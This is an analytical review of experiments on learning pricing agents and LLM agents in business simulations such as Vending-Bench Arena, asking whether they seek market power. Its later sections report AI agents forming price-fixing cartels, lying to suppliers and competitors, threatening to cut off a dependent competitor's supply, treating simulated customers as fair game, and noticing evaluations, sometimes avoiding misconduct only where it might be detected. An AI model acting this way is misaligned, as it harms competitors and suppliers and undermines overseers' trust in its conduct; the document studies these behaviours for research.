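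The result resembles Milgrom and Roberts's finding that deterrence can persist even if the incumbent almost never has to fight. It also shows why counting exits isn't enough to detect power-seeking. An obedient seller was more useful to the platform than an absent one, and the platform's ability to exclude the seller gave it control. Still, the platform learned only to use its power for profit. It acquired that power without giving anything up, because the experimenter had given it complete control over what customers saw.

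The same distinction applies to a larger group of experiments on electricity. A generating company can raise the price of power by withholding capacity, either by understating how much its plants can produce or by overstating its costs. *Capacity Withholding in Restructured Wholesale Power Markets* (Li and Tesfatsion, 2009) studies both methods in a simulated market with five learning generators. It also describes earlier work by Tellidou and Bakirtzis, whose generators learned to withhold capacity even when their only information was public price data. The 2022 review *Machine learning applications for electricity market agent-based models* reports a similar finding by Bakhshandeh and colleagues, that withholding affected the market price.

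*Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) models the British market with generators that learn how to bid. The generators could push up the price through their bids if they controlled enough capacity, but a price cap of £150 removed their market power. They couldn't withhold capacity in this model, a strategy left for future work.

A generator that holds back power usually helps its competitors rather than excluding them, because they can sell at the higher price too. In the market that Li and Tesfatsion used, no company could enter or leave, and a generator could go into debt indefinitely without having to close. Such experiments show agents using the market power that their size gives them, but the agents have no way to gain more of it by driving rivals out.

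### Forms of exclusion that researchers have hardly tested

Researchers have paid very little attention to learned entry deterrence. Most simulations of learning sellers concern collusion, and their designs don't allow agents to deter entry. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, describes the field's standard market as having two identical firms and no entry or exit. Such a market can't show whether an agent would build a second cinema screen to discourage a competitor. *Algorithmic Predation* allows exit but not entry, so its agents have no potential entrants to deter.

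Economists have also worked out when a supplier should cut off or disadvantage firms that compete with it, a practice called input foreclosure, but experiments in which a learning supplier discovers this are hard to find. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) applies the theory to companies that sell both access to AI models and their own applications. Such a company could give competing applications slower or less reliable service, or withhold its best models from them, and outsiders would have difficulty detecting this. The paper presents a formal model in which no agent learns.

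A test of either kind of exclusion would also need to make excluding a rival costly. If a simulated supplier can cut off a rival with one free action, an ordinary learner will probably find that action by accident. A strategy that requires several unprofitable steps before any gain is much harder to discover. The four-round price war is a short example, and it took a great many practice markets to learn.

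### Removing a rival for apples

Two experiments outside markets isolate the value of removing a competitor more cleanly than most pricing studies do. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained two agents to collect apples in a simple video game. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a while. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns no points, so the only benefit is having the apples to oneself until it returns.

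The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each set of conditions. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. This is what one would expect if agents learned to remove competitors only as far as it helped them collect apples, and it is stronger evidence of an instrumental goal than exclusion observed in a single market where it is profitable.

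Even so, the agents learned separately under each set of conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained where apples were scarce would stop shooting where they were plentiful. The researchers also measured how often an agent used the beam, a count that includes missed shots as well as removals.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes a related game with twelve agents, only one of which had a beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of a particular territory, and earned more there than they did while roaming over a larger area. Exclusion was profitable partly because the agent generally left enough of the resource to grow back, whereas the others usually overused the parts they shared. But the agent didn't have to win its position from equally equipped rivals, because the experimenters had given it the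 only beam.

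## What the collusion experiments show about reading motives from prices

Collusion experiments provide little direct evidence about exclusion, but they have led to a long debate about a problem that exclusion experiments share. Agents that earn high profits may have learned a strategy that produces them, or they may have failed to learn that undercutting each other would be profitable.

### Forcing a price cut

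Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained two Q-learning firms to set prices in a simulated market. Each firm could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each firm had charged, so it could be in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. With 15 prices to evaluate in each situation, its table held 3,375 estimates. After every period, the firm updated one of them:

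new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and the discount factor γ was 0.95. The firms first chose prices at random, then gradually relied more on their estimates.

Their products were similar but not identical, and each cost 1 to make. Two firms that cared only about current profit would charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both would charge about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured the "profit gain", which is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. Across a wide range of learning settings, the firms reached average profit gains between 0.70 and 0.90, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude.

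To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained firm to undercut the other for a single period. In a typical case, both firms had been charging 1.78, and the other firm responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The response made the original price cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the forced cut was small, both firms cut their prices further in the next period, which is easier to explain as punishment than as prices drifting back to a resting point.

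They also trained firms in conditions where collusion can't work. Firms with no memory can't punish a price cut, and their profit gains were only slightly higher than the spacing of the 15 available prices alone would produce. Firms that give little weight to future profits have little to lose from punishment, and lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the profit gain from over 0.8 to 0.16. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, however, firms restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory, so the high prices in that experiment may have come from a failure to learn.

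No firm could leave this market, so the agents could not exclude anyone. When one firm's cost was 0.25 and the other's was 1, the profit gain was still 0.71, and the less efficient firm got a disproportionate share of the benefit. In *Algorithmic Predation*, where firms could fail, a firm with a much smaller cost advantage drove its rivals out.

### A punishment pattern without collusion

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute that Q-learning systematically learns to collude. They reduced the game to two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, so that they could list every possible strategy. A firm's profit in each period is then:

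| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

Three strategies can form an equilibrium if both firms use them: always charging the low price; charging the high price until somebody undercuts, then the low price for ever; and charging the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. Only the last two punish undercutting, and about 43 per cent of 1,000 simulations ended with both firms using one of them. Another 53 per cent ended with strategies that weren't in equilibrium. Even so, both firms charged the high price about three quarters of the time, so punishment in equilibrium can't explain all the high prices.

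They also constructed a pair of strategies that would pass the forced-deviation test without being an equilibrium. Suppose bakery A charges the low price only after it has undercut bakery B, and B charges the low price only after A has undercut it. If an experimenter makes A undercut B, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. A gains 0.030 in the first period and loses 0.115 in the second, which looks like effective punishment. But if the experimenter makes B undercut A, A doesn't react, and B keeps the extra 0.030. B could profit this way in every period, so the strategies aren't an equilibrium, and the experimenter needs to test both firms to find this out.

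Calvano and colleagues partly guarded against this error by also calculating each firm's best reply to the other's strategy. In their main experiment, both firms were playing best replies in about half of the sessions, and the average firm could have increased its profit by only about 0.2 per cent by switching to its best reply. At these prices, a firm could have earned roughly a tenth more by permanently undercutting a rival that never reacted, so the rivals' reactions must have been supporting many of the high prices. For the 15-price game, Den Boer and colleagues claim only that the price pattern doesn't prove this, not that it is false.

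Their criticism of the profit measure is harder to answer. The 15 available prices ran from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, so two firms choosing among them at random would have a profit gain of about 0.5. If the prices were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn less than competitive pricing. Den Boer and colleagues also point out that, at a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1 per cent of a firm's total discounted profit. The firms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on their strategies. Training therefore produced strategies that would be profitable from then on, but learning them added almost nothing to the firms' discounted profit, counted from the start of training.

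A firm that wanted profit might also choose a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, a standard method that shifts probability towards actions that have earned high rewards. With very patient firms, two Q-learners had a profit gain of 0.49 each. When one firm used Exp3 instead, its profit gain was 0.62 and the Q-learner's was 0.26.

### Profitable mistakes

Poor exploration can keep prices high without a threat of punishment. A firm may try a low price a few times while its rival is also experimenting, get poor results by chance, and stop trying it before discovering that it would usually be profitable. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin identified insufficient exploration as one cause of what they called "seemingly collusive" outcomes. They also criticized using one-period price cuts to infer punishment. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found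 that prices became competitive when an algorithm updated its estimates for all prices after each period, including prices it hadn't charged.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that both explanations applied in simulated financial markets. Their Q-learning traders had private information about an asset and earned more if they all traded on it cautiously, because aggressive trading reveals the information through the price. In some markets, the traders learned to punish anyone who traded too aggressively, which the researchers call collusion through "artificial intelligence". In markets with more random trading by others, they colluded through "artificial stupidity". When an aggressive trade happened to lose money, the algorithm estimated its value as low and then avoided it, so it rarely corrected the mistake. Every trader had this bias, so they all traded cautiously and profited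 from it.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives an even clearer case. In its market, the cheaper of two firms gets all the customers, so competition should push prices down almost to cost, and with most pairs of learning algorithms it did. But two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours options it hasn't tried much, kept prices 93 per cent of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. Each copy learned only from its own profits, so it couldn't recognize a rival's price cut. Either firm could have earned far more by undercutting the other.

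These cases matter for instrumental convergence because the agents benefited from their mistakes. If an experimenter looked only at profit, a group of agents that had failed to find their best individual actions would seem unusually good at pursuing their goal.

### Newer learning algorithms

Algorithms that use neural networks can generalize from one price to similar ones, so they can learn faster than algorithms that use tables. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested both kinds in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Two Q-learners with tables had a profit gain of about 0.6. Two agents using DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, had a gain of about 0.1, and two using PPO had almost none. The gap was smaller in other markets. For example, PPO's profit gain reached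 0.34 when each firm could serve only a limited number of customers.

Deng and colleagues then froze a trained Q-learner's strategy and let a new DQN or PPO agent learn to compete with it. The new agents settled on a price of about 1.6, while the Q-learners kept charging about 1.8 and earned roughly the competitive profit. A strategy that reliably punished undercutting would have made the lower price unprofitable. The Q-learners had presumably learned to respond to one familiar partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained firms with rivals they had not trained against, the profit gain likewise fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 before the firms adapted.

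Frick used a different neural-network method, soft actor-critic, and found collusion in only some cases. After 50,000 periods, the average profit gain was about 0.3, and 36 per cent of the forced price cuts were unprofitable. Most of the profitable ones gained very little. Unprofitable cuts are evidence of collusion only when prices are also high, because a firm at competitive prices has little to gain by changing its price even if nobody punishes it. In Frick's experiment, 41 per cent of forced cuts were unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level.

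The two studies disagree about PPO. Frick reports that it quickly reached profit gains above 0.8 by charging high prices regardless of what its rival did, but Deng and colleagues found almost no gain in a market with the same costs and demand. Differences in how they set up the algorithm could explain this. Deng and colleagues, for example, limited it to 15 prices. A result from one version of one algorithm is weak evidence about profit-seeking agents in general.

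### The effect of harmless-looking words

Language models can price products without first playing a market hundreds of thousands of times. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4. They first checked that a model could find a good price when it had no competitors, because a model that couldn't would reveal little about strategy. Two copies then competed for 300 periods in a market like Calvano's. In each period, each copy received the prices and results from the last 100 periods and the plans and insights it had written for itself the period before.

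The researchers compared two prompts. Both told the model to maximize long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Neither mentioned collusion or punishment. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts but much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. Charging more than the monopoly price lowers profit even for a cartel, so better strategy can't explain all of the difference.

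The models' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, especially with the first prompt. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a simulation, replaced the model's plans with text expressing concern about a price war, and reran the simulation from there. The model then set higher prices. This is much better evidence than the plans alone, although the inserted text may also have worked as an instruction.

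In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the comparison with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices, but only 5 per cent of runs exceeded the monopoly price, and with the second prompt the average price was below the competitive level. In the original experiment, firms followed their competitor's last price more closely with the first prompt, as they should if punishment was keeping prices high, but in Garra's they did so with the second prompt, which led to lower prices.

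Garra also added a third seller that chose its prices at random around the old competitive level. With it in the market, the competitive price for the two language-model firms was about 1.38, but they charged an average of 1.33 under one prompt and 1.29 under the other. Pricing low could not win them a monopoly, because the third seller couldn't leave and didn't react to anything they did. Someone who saw only the prices could still easily mistake this ordinary mispricing for predation, an attempt to drive the third seller out. There were only seven runs for each prompt.

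### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues found that how a language model is connected to a market can matter as much as the prompt. In one set-up, the model saw the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices high even when the cheaper firm got every customer. In another, the model saw only a summary of its own results and gave probabilities for choosing prices over the next 25 periods. Two of these agents cut their prices almost to the lowest available.

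The researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time in a market with less intense competition. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history had the largest effects, though results varied widely between runs. At least 96 per cent of the models' written reasoning notes discussed how to deal with the rival when the models could see the full history and the rival's prices, compared with at most 6 per cent when they had only summaries and couldn't see the rival's prices.

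The agents that saw only their own results still earned 71 to 72 per cent of all profits over 2,000 periods against four kinds of learning algorithm, mostly by charging less while the algorithms were still experimenting. If firms in this market could go bankrupt, some of the slower learners might have failed, and the record would look like predation. However, Bichler and colleagues reproduced the agents' prices fairly accurately with a simple rule that favours recently profitable prices, changes prices gradually and raises them cautiously. Like the fixed price schedules in *Algorithmic Predation*, the rule contains no model of the rival.

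Agents can also share a market by product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues had language models compete in several products at once, and found that individual models came to dominate particular products. If two bakeries did this, one might stop selling cakes and the other bread. Someone looking only at the cake market would see a competitor leave and the survivor gain market power, just as after a successful price war. The bakeries might have tacitly agreed not to compete, or each might be selling what it makes most cheaply. An experimenter could distinguish these by preventing the bakery that gave up cakes from selling bread. If it had given up cakes only in return for being left alone in bread, it should start selling cakes again.

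### Using the same tests for exclusion

An experimenter can adapt the forced-deviation test to exclusion by interrupting a price war. Besides guaranteeing the rival's survival, as in the earlier tests of motive, the experimenter could force an agent selling bread below cost to charge its normal price for a month and see whether it then resumes the war. As with bakeries A and B, the experimenter should test both firms, since the war may be profitable only because the weaker bakery is responding badly.

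Calvano and colleagues' test with short-sighted firms also has a direct equivalent. In the first bakery example, a three-month price war costs 3,000 a month, and each later month without a competitor brings in an extra 1,500. If the monopoly lasts for ever, the war pays when

1,500γ³ / (1 − γ) > 3,000(1 + γ + γ²)

which simplifies to γ³ > 2/3, or γ above about 0.87. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.95 should therefore fight, and one trained with 0.80 shouldn't. If both fight, the later monopoly profits probably aren't the reason. Changing the discount factor can also affect how well an agent learns, however. Calvano and colleagues suspected this when profit gains rose slightly at the very lowest discount factors. It is therefore worth using the earlier matched markets as well, since they leave the agent alone and change only whether a new baker takes over the empty premises.

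Changing the market can also make learning harder. When Calvano and colleagues let an outside firm enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 0.6, and fewer than 10 per cent of sessions ended in equilibrium. An agent that stops fighting price wars once new bakeries can open may have learned that they are no longer profitable, or it may have failed to learn a good strategy. Calculating its best reply, as Calvano and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

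Experimenters should also repeat the test with several algorithms or, for language models, with several prompts and ways of presenting the market. A prompt that mentions "competitors" may encourage undercutting even if the stated goal is the same. They also need to measure how often rivals fail when agents set prices at random. If random pricing bankrupts a rival in 35 per cent of runs, a trained agent that does so in 40 per cent may have learned very little about exclusion.

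## Language models running competing businesses in simulation

In the pricing games, an agent could affect its competitors only through its own price. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses, has built a simulation in which language-model agents also choose suppliers, write to one another and trade. In one test, a model turned a competitor into its customer and then threatened to stop supplying it. Agents with this much freedom can seek power in ways nobody planned for. But they can also have many more reasons for what they do, and the goal Andon Labs gave them makes those reasons hard to separate.

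### A simulated year of vending machines

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a single model runs a vending-machine business for one simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, keep the machine stocked and handle complaints. Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark also mentions obstacles such as adversarial suppliers and delays. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

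In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each gets its own score. According to TechFeed, the agents know that their competitors are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

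An agent could try to bankrupt a competitor, but the rules make this slow. Each business pays a fee of $2 a day, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, so the initial $500 would last 250 days if an agent spent nothing else. Even if one agent took every customer from the first day, a cautious competitor might survive for eight months, leaving the first agent less than four months to recover its losses before the simulation ended. A competitor that kept buying stock it couldn't sell would fail sooner. Most of the conduct Andon Labs has reported involves cartels, deception and control over supplies, which can all be profitable while the competitor is still in business.

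### A competitor that became a customer

The case closest to foreclosure appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Andon Labs had an earlier version of Mythos Preview compete with two other Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Mythos version began selling goods to a competitor, which came to depend on it, and then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the other models did anything similar. The Mythos version also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that a supplier had forgotten to bill.

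The Mythos agent used its threat to control a competitor rather than remove it. Courthoud's simulated platform did much the same when it hid a seller that departed from the platform's target prices. But Courthoud gave the platform control over what customers saw, whereas the Mythos agent created its own leverage by trading. The Mythos agent's behavior is therefore better evidence of acquiring power, rather than just using it.

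The model's leverage depended on the competitor's alternatives. Every agent can search for suppliers, so losing one wholesaler should hurt only until another delivers. But an agent that has already lost money to a dishonest supplier may be reluctant to leave one that delivers. Anthropic doesn't report whether the competitor gave in, or in how many games the model made such a threat.

The agent may also have started selling to its competitor simply for the profit. If it buys cans for $1.00 and sells them to the competitor for $1.30, it earns 30 cents a can whether or not it ever makes a threat. An experimenter could test whether the agent wanted the profit or the leverage by applying the same idea as the rival-viability test: give the competitor a second reliable wholesaler that also charges $1.30, and tell the agent about it. The profit would be enough to explain the deal if the agent still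 offered it, but an agent that lost interest had probably wanted control over its competitor.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later model, Claude Fable 5, planning a similar arrangement with a competitor in June. The model expected to make money from the deal, and wrote that it was "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is a very explicit statement of power-seeking, but it is only a stated reason. It would be more convincing if Fable 5 had accepted a lower price to get the competitor to sign up.

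In July, according to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its terms on retail prices. This also uses supply to influence a competitor's prices, but a competitor that refuses loses only the discount. That difference may matter little to a competitor with no other source of stock.

### Cartels and price wars

Collusion was much more common in these reports than control over supplies. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later. It sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors desperate for stock.

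Sending a competitor to an expensive supplier raises the competitor's costs, just as the merged flour mill raised its rival's costs in the model by Ordover, Saloner and Salop. But the mill had to give up a customer to do this, while Opus 4.6 only had to send a misleading email. Because Opus 4.6 gave up almost nothing to harm its competitor, its behavior is little evidence of what it would sacrifice for power.

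Andon Labs concluded that Mythos Preview had deceived others and sought power, and that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had done the same. In Opus 4.8, released in May, it found only price-fixing, and less of it than in the earlier models. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed to coordinate with competitors and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also frequently threatened a price war against anyone who broke an agreement. Opus 4.8 told one competitor, Eastport, that it and another agent had far deeper reserves and that Eastport "would bleed out first".

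The email's threat fits the long-purse theory of predation, except that Opus 4.8 was trying to get Eastport to raise its prices again rather than go out of business. It promised to hold its own prices if Eastport did so. A price war would have been expensive for everyone, so Eastport might have doubted the threat, just as the competitors in Selten's chain-store game doubt that the chain will fight. Andon Labs classed such cases as price-fixing and reported that it found none of the earlier models' power-seeking behavior in Opus 4.8. But a threat to ruin a competitor could reasonably count as power-seeking, so comparisons between models depend partly on how Andon Labs labels their behavior.

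Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in five Arena games and was the only model that proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

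NeuronFeed, a site that summarizes AI news, describes a case in which Fable 5 told a competitor that it wouldn't agree to fix prices, while reasoning privately that matching the others' higher prices would probably maximize everyone's profit. This may have been a careful reading of the law, since a company can sometimes lawfully decide on its own to match a high price even when agreeing with competitors to do so would be illegal. Either way, an experimenter who looked for cartels only in the emails would have missed this reasoning.

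In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol organized a cartel and then undercut the other members to win their customers. Reece (2026) quotes the news site TechCrunch on the game, which Sol played against Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

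A one-cent difference in price matters when customers almost always choose the cheapest machine. Suppose they buy 300 bottles a month. If the three agents share the sales equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of 100 × $0.65 = $65. If Sol charges $2.14 and everyone buys from it, it makes 300 × $0.64 = $192 and the others make nothing until they respond. Sol would gain from this price cut even if both competitors were certain to survive, so the cut isn't predation.

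The pattern changed again in September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in four Arena games between those three models (Grok 4.7 is from Elon Musk's company xAI). Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

All three models still deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda that actually cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule is sensible because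 models often misremember prices. But cheating a supplier lowers an agent's costs without giving it power over its competitors, so these lies are evidence that the models will break rules for profit, not that they seek market power.

### A goal that includes beating the others

According to Anthropic's report, Andon Labs instructed the agents in the Mythos Preview test to outperform their competitors and "maximize your profits relative to theirs". At the end of the year, Andon Labs would shut down all but the most profitable agents.

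An agent that wants to be ahead of its competitors wants them to do badly as an end in itself, as well as for the customers it might gain. Suppose an action costs agent A $200 and costs its only competitor, B, $500. If A wants profit, it should avoid the action unless it brings in more than $200 later. If A wants to be ahead of B, the action is worth taking even if B never goes out of business and A never recovers the $200, because it increases A's lead by $300.

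The tests of motive therefore don't work as intended. They check whether an agent would still choose an action if it had no effect on the rival's survival. Here A would, because harming B is part of its final goal, so the action counts as ordinary competition. To show that A seeks power as a means, an experimenter would need to find it giving up some of its lead now for a bigger lead later.

A scoring rule that rewards being ahead changes even the incentive to sell wholesale. Suppose a competitor buys cans from the wholesaler for $1.30, sells them for $2.00, and would otherwise have had an empty machine. Each can earns the wholesaler 30 cents and the competitor 70 cents, so both profit but the wholesaler loses 40 cents relative to the competitor. An agent trying to get ahead should refuse this deal unless it gets something else in return, such as control over the competitor's prices. The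 behavior that looks most like foreclosure could therefore follow directly from the scoring rule.

The cartels are harder to explain by a goal of relative profit, because a cartel that raises every agent's profit by $1,000 changes nobody's lead. Two agents can't both gain on each other, so if they are the only competitors, they have no reason to collude. They could collude to gain on a third, but Opus 4.6 recruited every competitor in its game. It may have expected to benefit more than the others, or it may have been pursuing absolute profit regardless of its instructions. Sol's one-cent betrayal, by contrast, is what an agent pursuing relative profit would do.

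*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes misconduct as more pronounced in the Arena than in the single-player game. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the Arena also adds an email system and, in the Mythos Preview test at least, a relative goal and a threat of shutdown. Andon Labs could find out which of these made the difference by running the same Arena games with agents told only to maximize their own balance.

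### The threat of shutdown and the knowledge that it is a game

Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will try to avoid shutdown even if nobody mentions shutdown. Andon Labs tells the agents that the losers will be shut down, which spoils the test of this prediction. Its instructions include profit, first place and survival, so an agent that threatens a competitor's supply might be pursuing any of the three.

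The sentence also makes power useful for longer. Control over a competitor is worth nothing on the last day of a game that ends after a year, but an agent that expects to continue operating has a reason to care about what comes next. The experimenter has also told it that most of its competition may disappear if it wins, which in effect offers the exclusion of competitors as a prize. Repeating the game with a promise that every agent will continue would show how much this matters.

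Many of the agents noticed that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 considered whether other agents might use a reporting tool against it for colluding, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and went ahead. On another occasion it turned down a cartel as risky and probably against the rules.

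One defence of a language model's conduct in a simulation is that people who bankrupt their friends in a board game haven't shown that they would do the same in business. Andon Labs' co-founder replied that it is less clear with models than with people that they reliably distinguish a simulation from reality in a way that limits what they do. Fable 5's own reasoning also weakens the defence. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to, which it would have had no reason to do if it had regarded everything in the game as harmless.

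Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depended on how easy a behavior was to detect, since fraud is easier to flag than tacit collusion. It saw something similar in Opus 4.8, which seemed to decline misconduct to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that avoids misconduct only because it might be caught would be a worrying choice to run a real company. But a few lines of reasoning are weak evidence of a model's motives, and Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

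A model may also notice that it is being tested without saying so. In separate safety tests reported by Anthropic, an early version of Mythos Preview correctly told evaluations from real use 78 per cent of the time when asked, but raised the possibility of a test in only 12 per cent of evaluations when nobody asked. A model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Researchers therefore can't assume that the Arena exaggerates what the models would do in a real market.

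### Few games, and aggressors that lost

Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. If both models had the same tendency to form cartels, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.10 by Fisher's exact test. With one fewer cartel from Opus 4.8, that probability would have been about 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

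The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is much clearer. Opus 5 formed or proposed a cartel in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four. If the two models were equally likely to do this, the probability of such a split would be about 0.005. The models faced different opponents, but opponents' unwillingness to join a cartel wouldn't by itself explain the result, because Andon Labs also counted proposals, and Opus 5.5 could have made those to anyone. The opponents could still have influenced Opus 5.5 in other ways, for instance by writing fewer emails.

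Aggressive models did not reliably finish ahead. The table lists five rounds from 2026 and the conduct that Andon Labs or the press reported in each.

| Month | Order of finish | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices and threatened price wars |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ahead of Fable 5 | Fable 5 initiated every cartel |
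| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400), Opus 5 (about $7,000), Kimi K3 (about $3,200) | Sol broke its own price agreement; Opus 5 colluded |
| September | GPT-6 Sol ($10,530), Opus 5.5 ($8,094), Grok 4.7 ($7,930) | No cartels; all three deceived suppliers |

The April result comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which cites a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praising GPT-5.5's "clean tactics". Altman stood to benefit from the comparison, but Andon Labs has also used earlier GPT models as its example of scoring well without misconduct. The July balances come from TechFeed. Some press reports say Opus 5 won the Arena with $11,182, but this was its average in the single-player game.

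These rankings can't show whether aggression raises profits, because the models also differ in basic competence. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice those Opus 4.7 accepted and often left its machine mostly empty, and a cartel was unlikely to make up for these mistakes. Fable 5 might have finished even further behind without its cartels, or it might have done better by spending its time on stock and prices.

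A high price may also be a mistake. Opus 4.8 charged well above its competitors for a Coke and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, writing about "premium positioning", but it didn't have the market power to support such a price. The model earned more when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's memory and forced it to summarize its past more often, so it forgot things. If so, reasoning effort could also affect how well a model remembers its agreements and grudges.

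To test whether threats or cartels are profitable, researchers would have to run the same model against the same opponents with and without email. If the model earned just as much without email, its threats and cartels would not have increased its profits.

In Andon Labs' December competition, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invented their own businesses and ran them in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each one, and that all fifteen lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, largely because it spent so little. The businesses offered services as different as translations and funeral programmes, so an agent could hardly improve its ranking by hurting another. The Arena experiment that would help most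 is the reverse, with the opportunity to exclude competitors but no ranking.

### Twenty models and a simpler instruction

A study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with Andon Labs, comes closer to that experiment. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes the goal as maximizing profit for a year and doesn't mention beating competitors. The researchers neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade it. These instructions were more neutral than those in Vending-Bench 2, which tell a model to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance and could be taken as permission to break rules.

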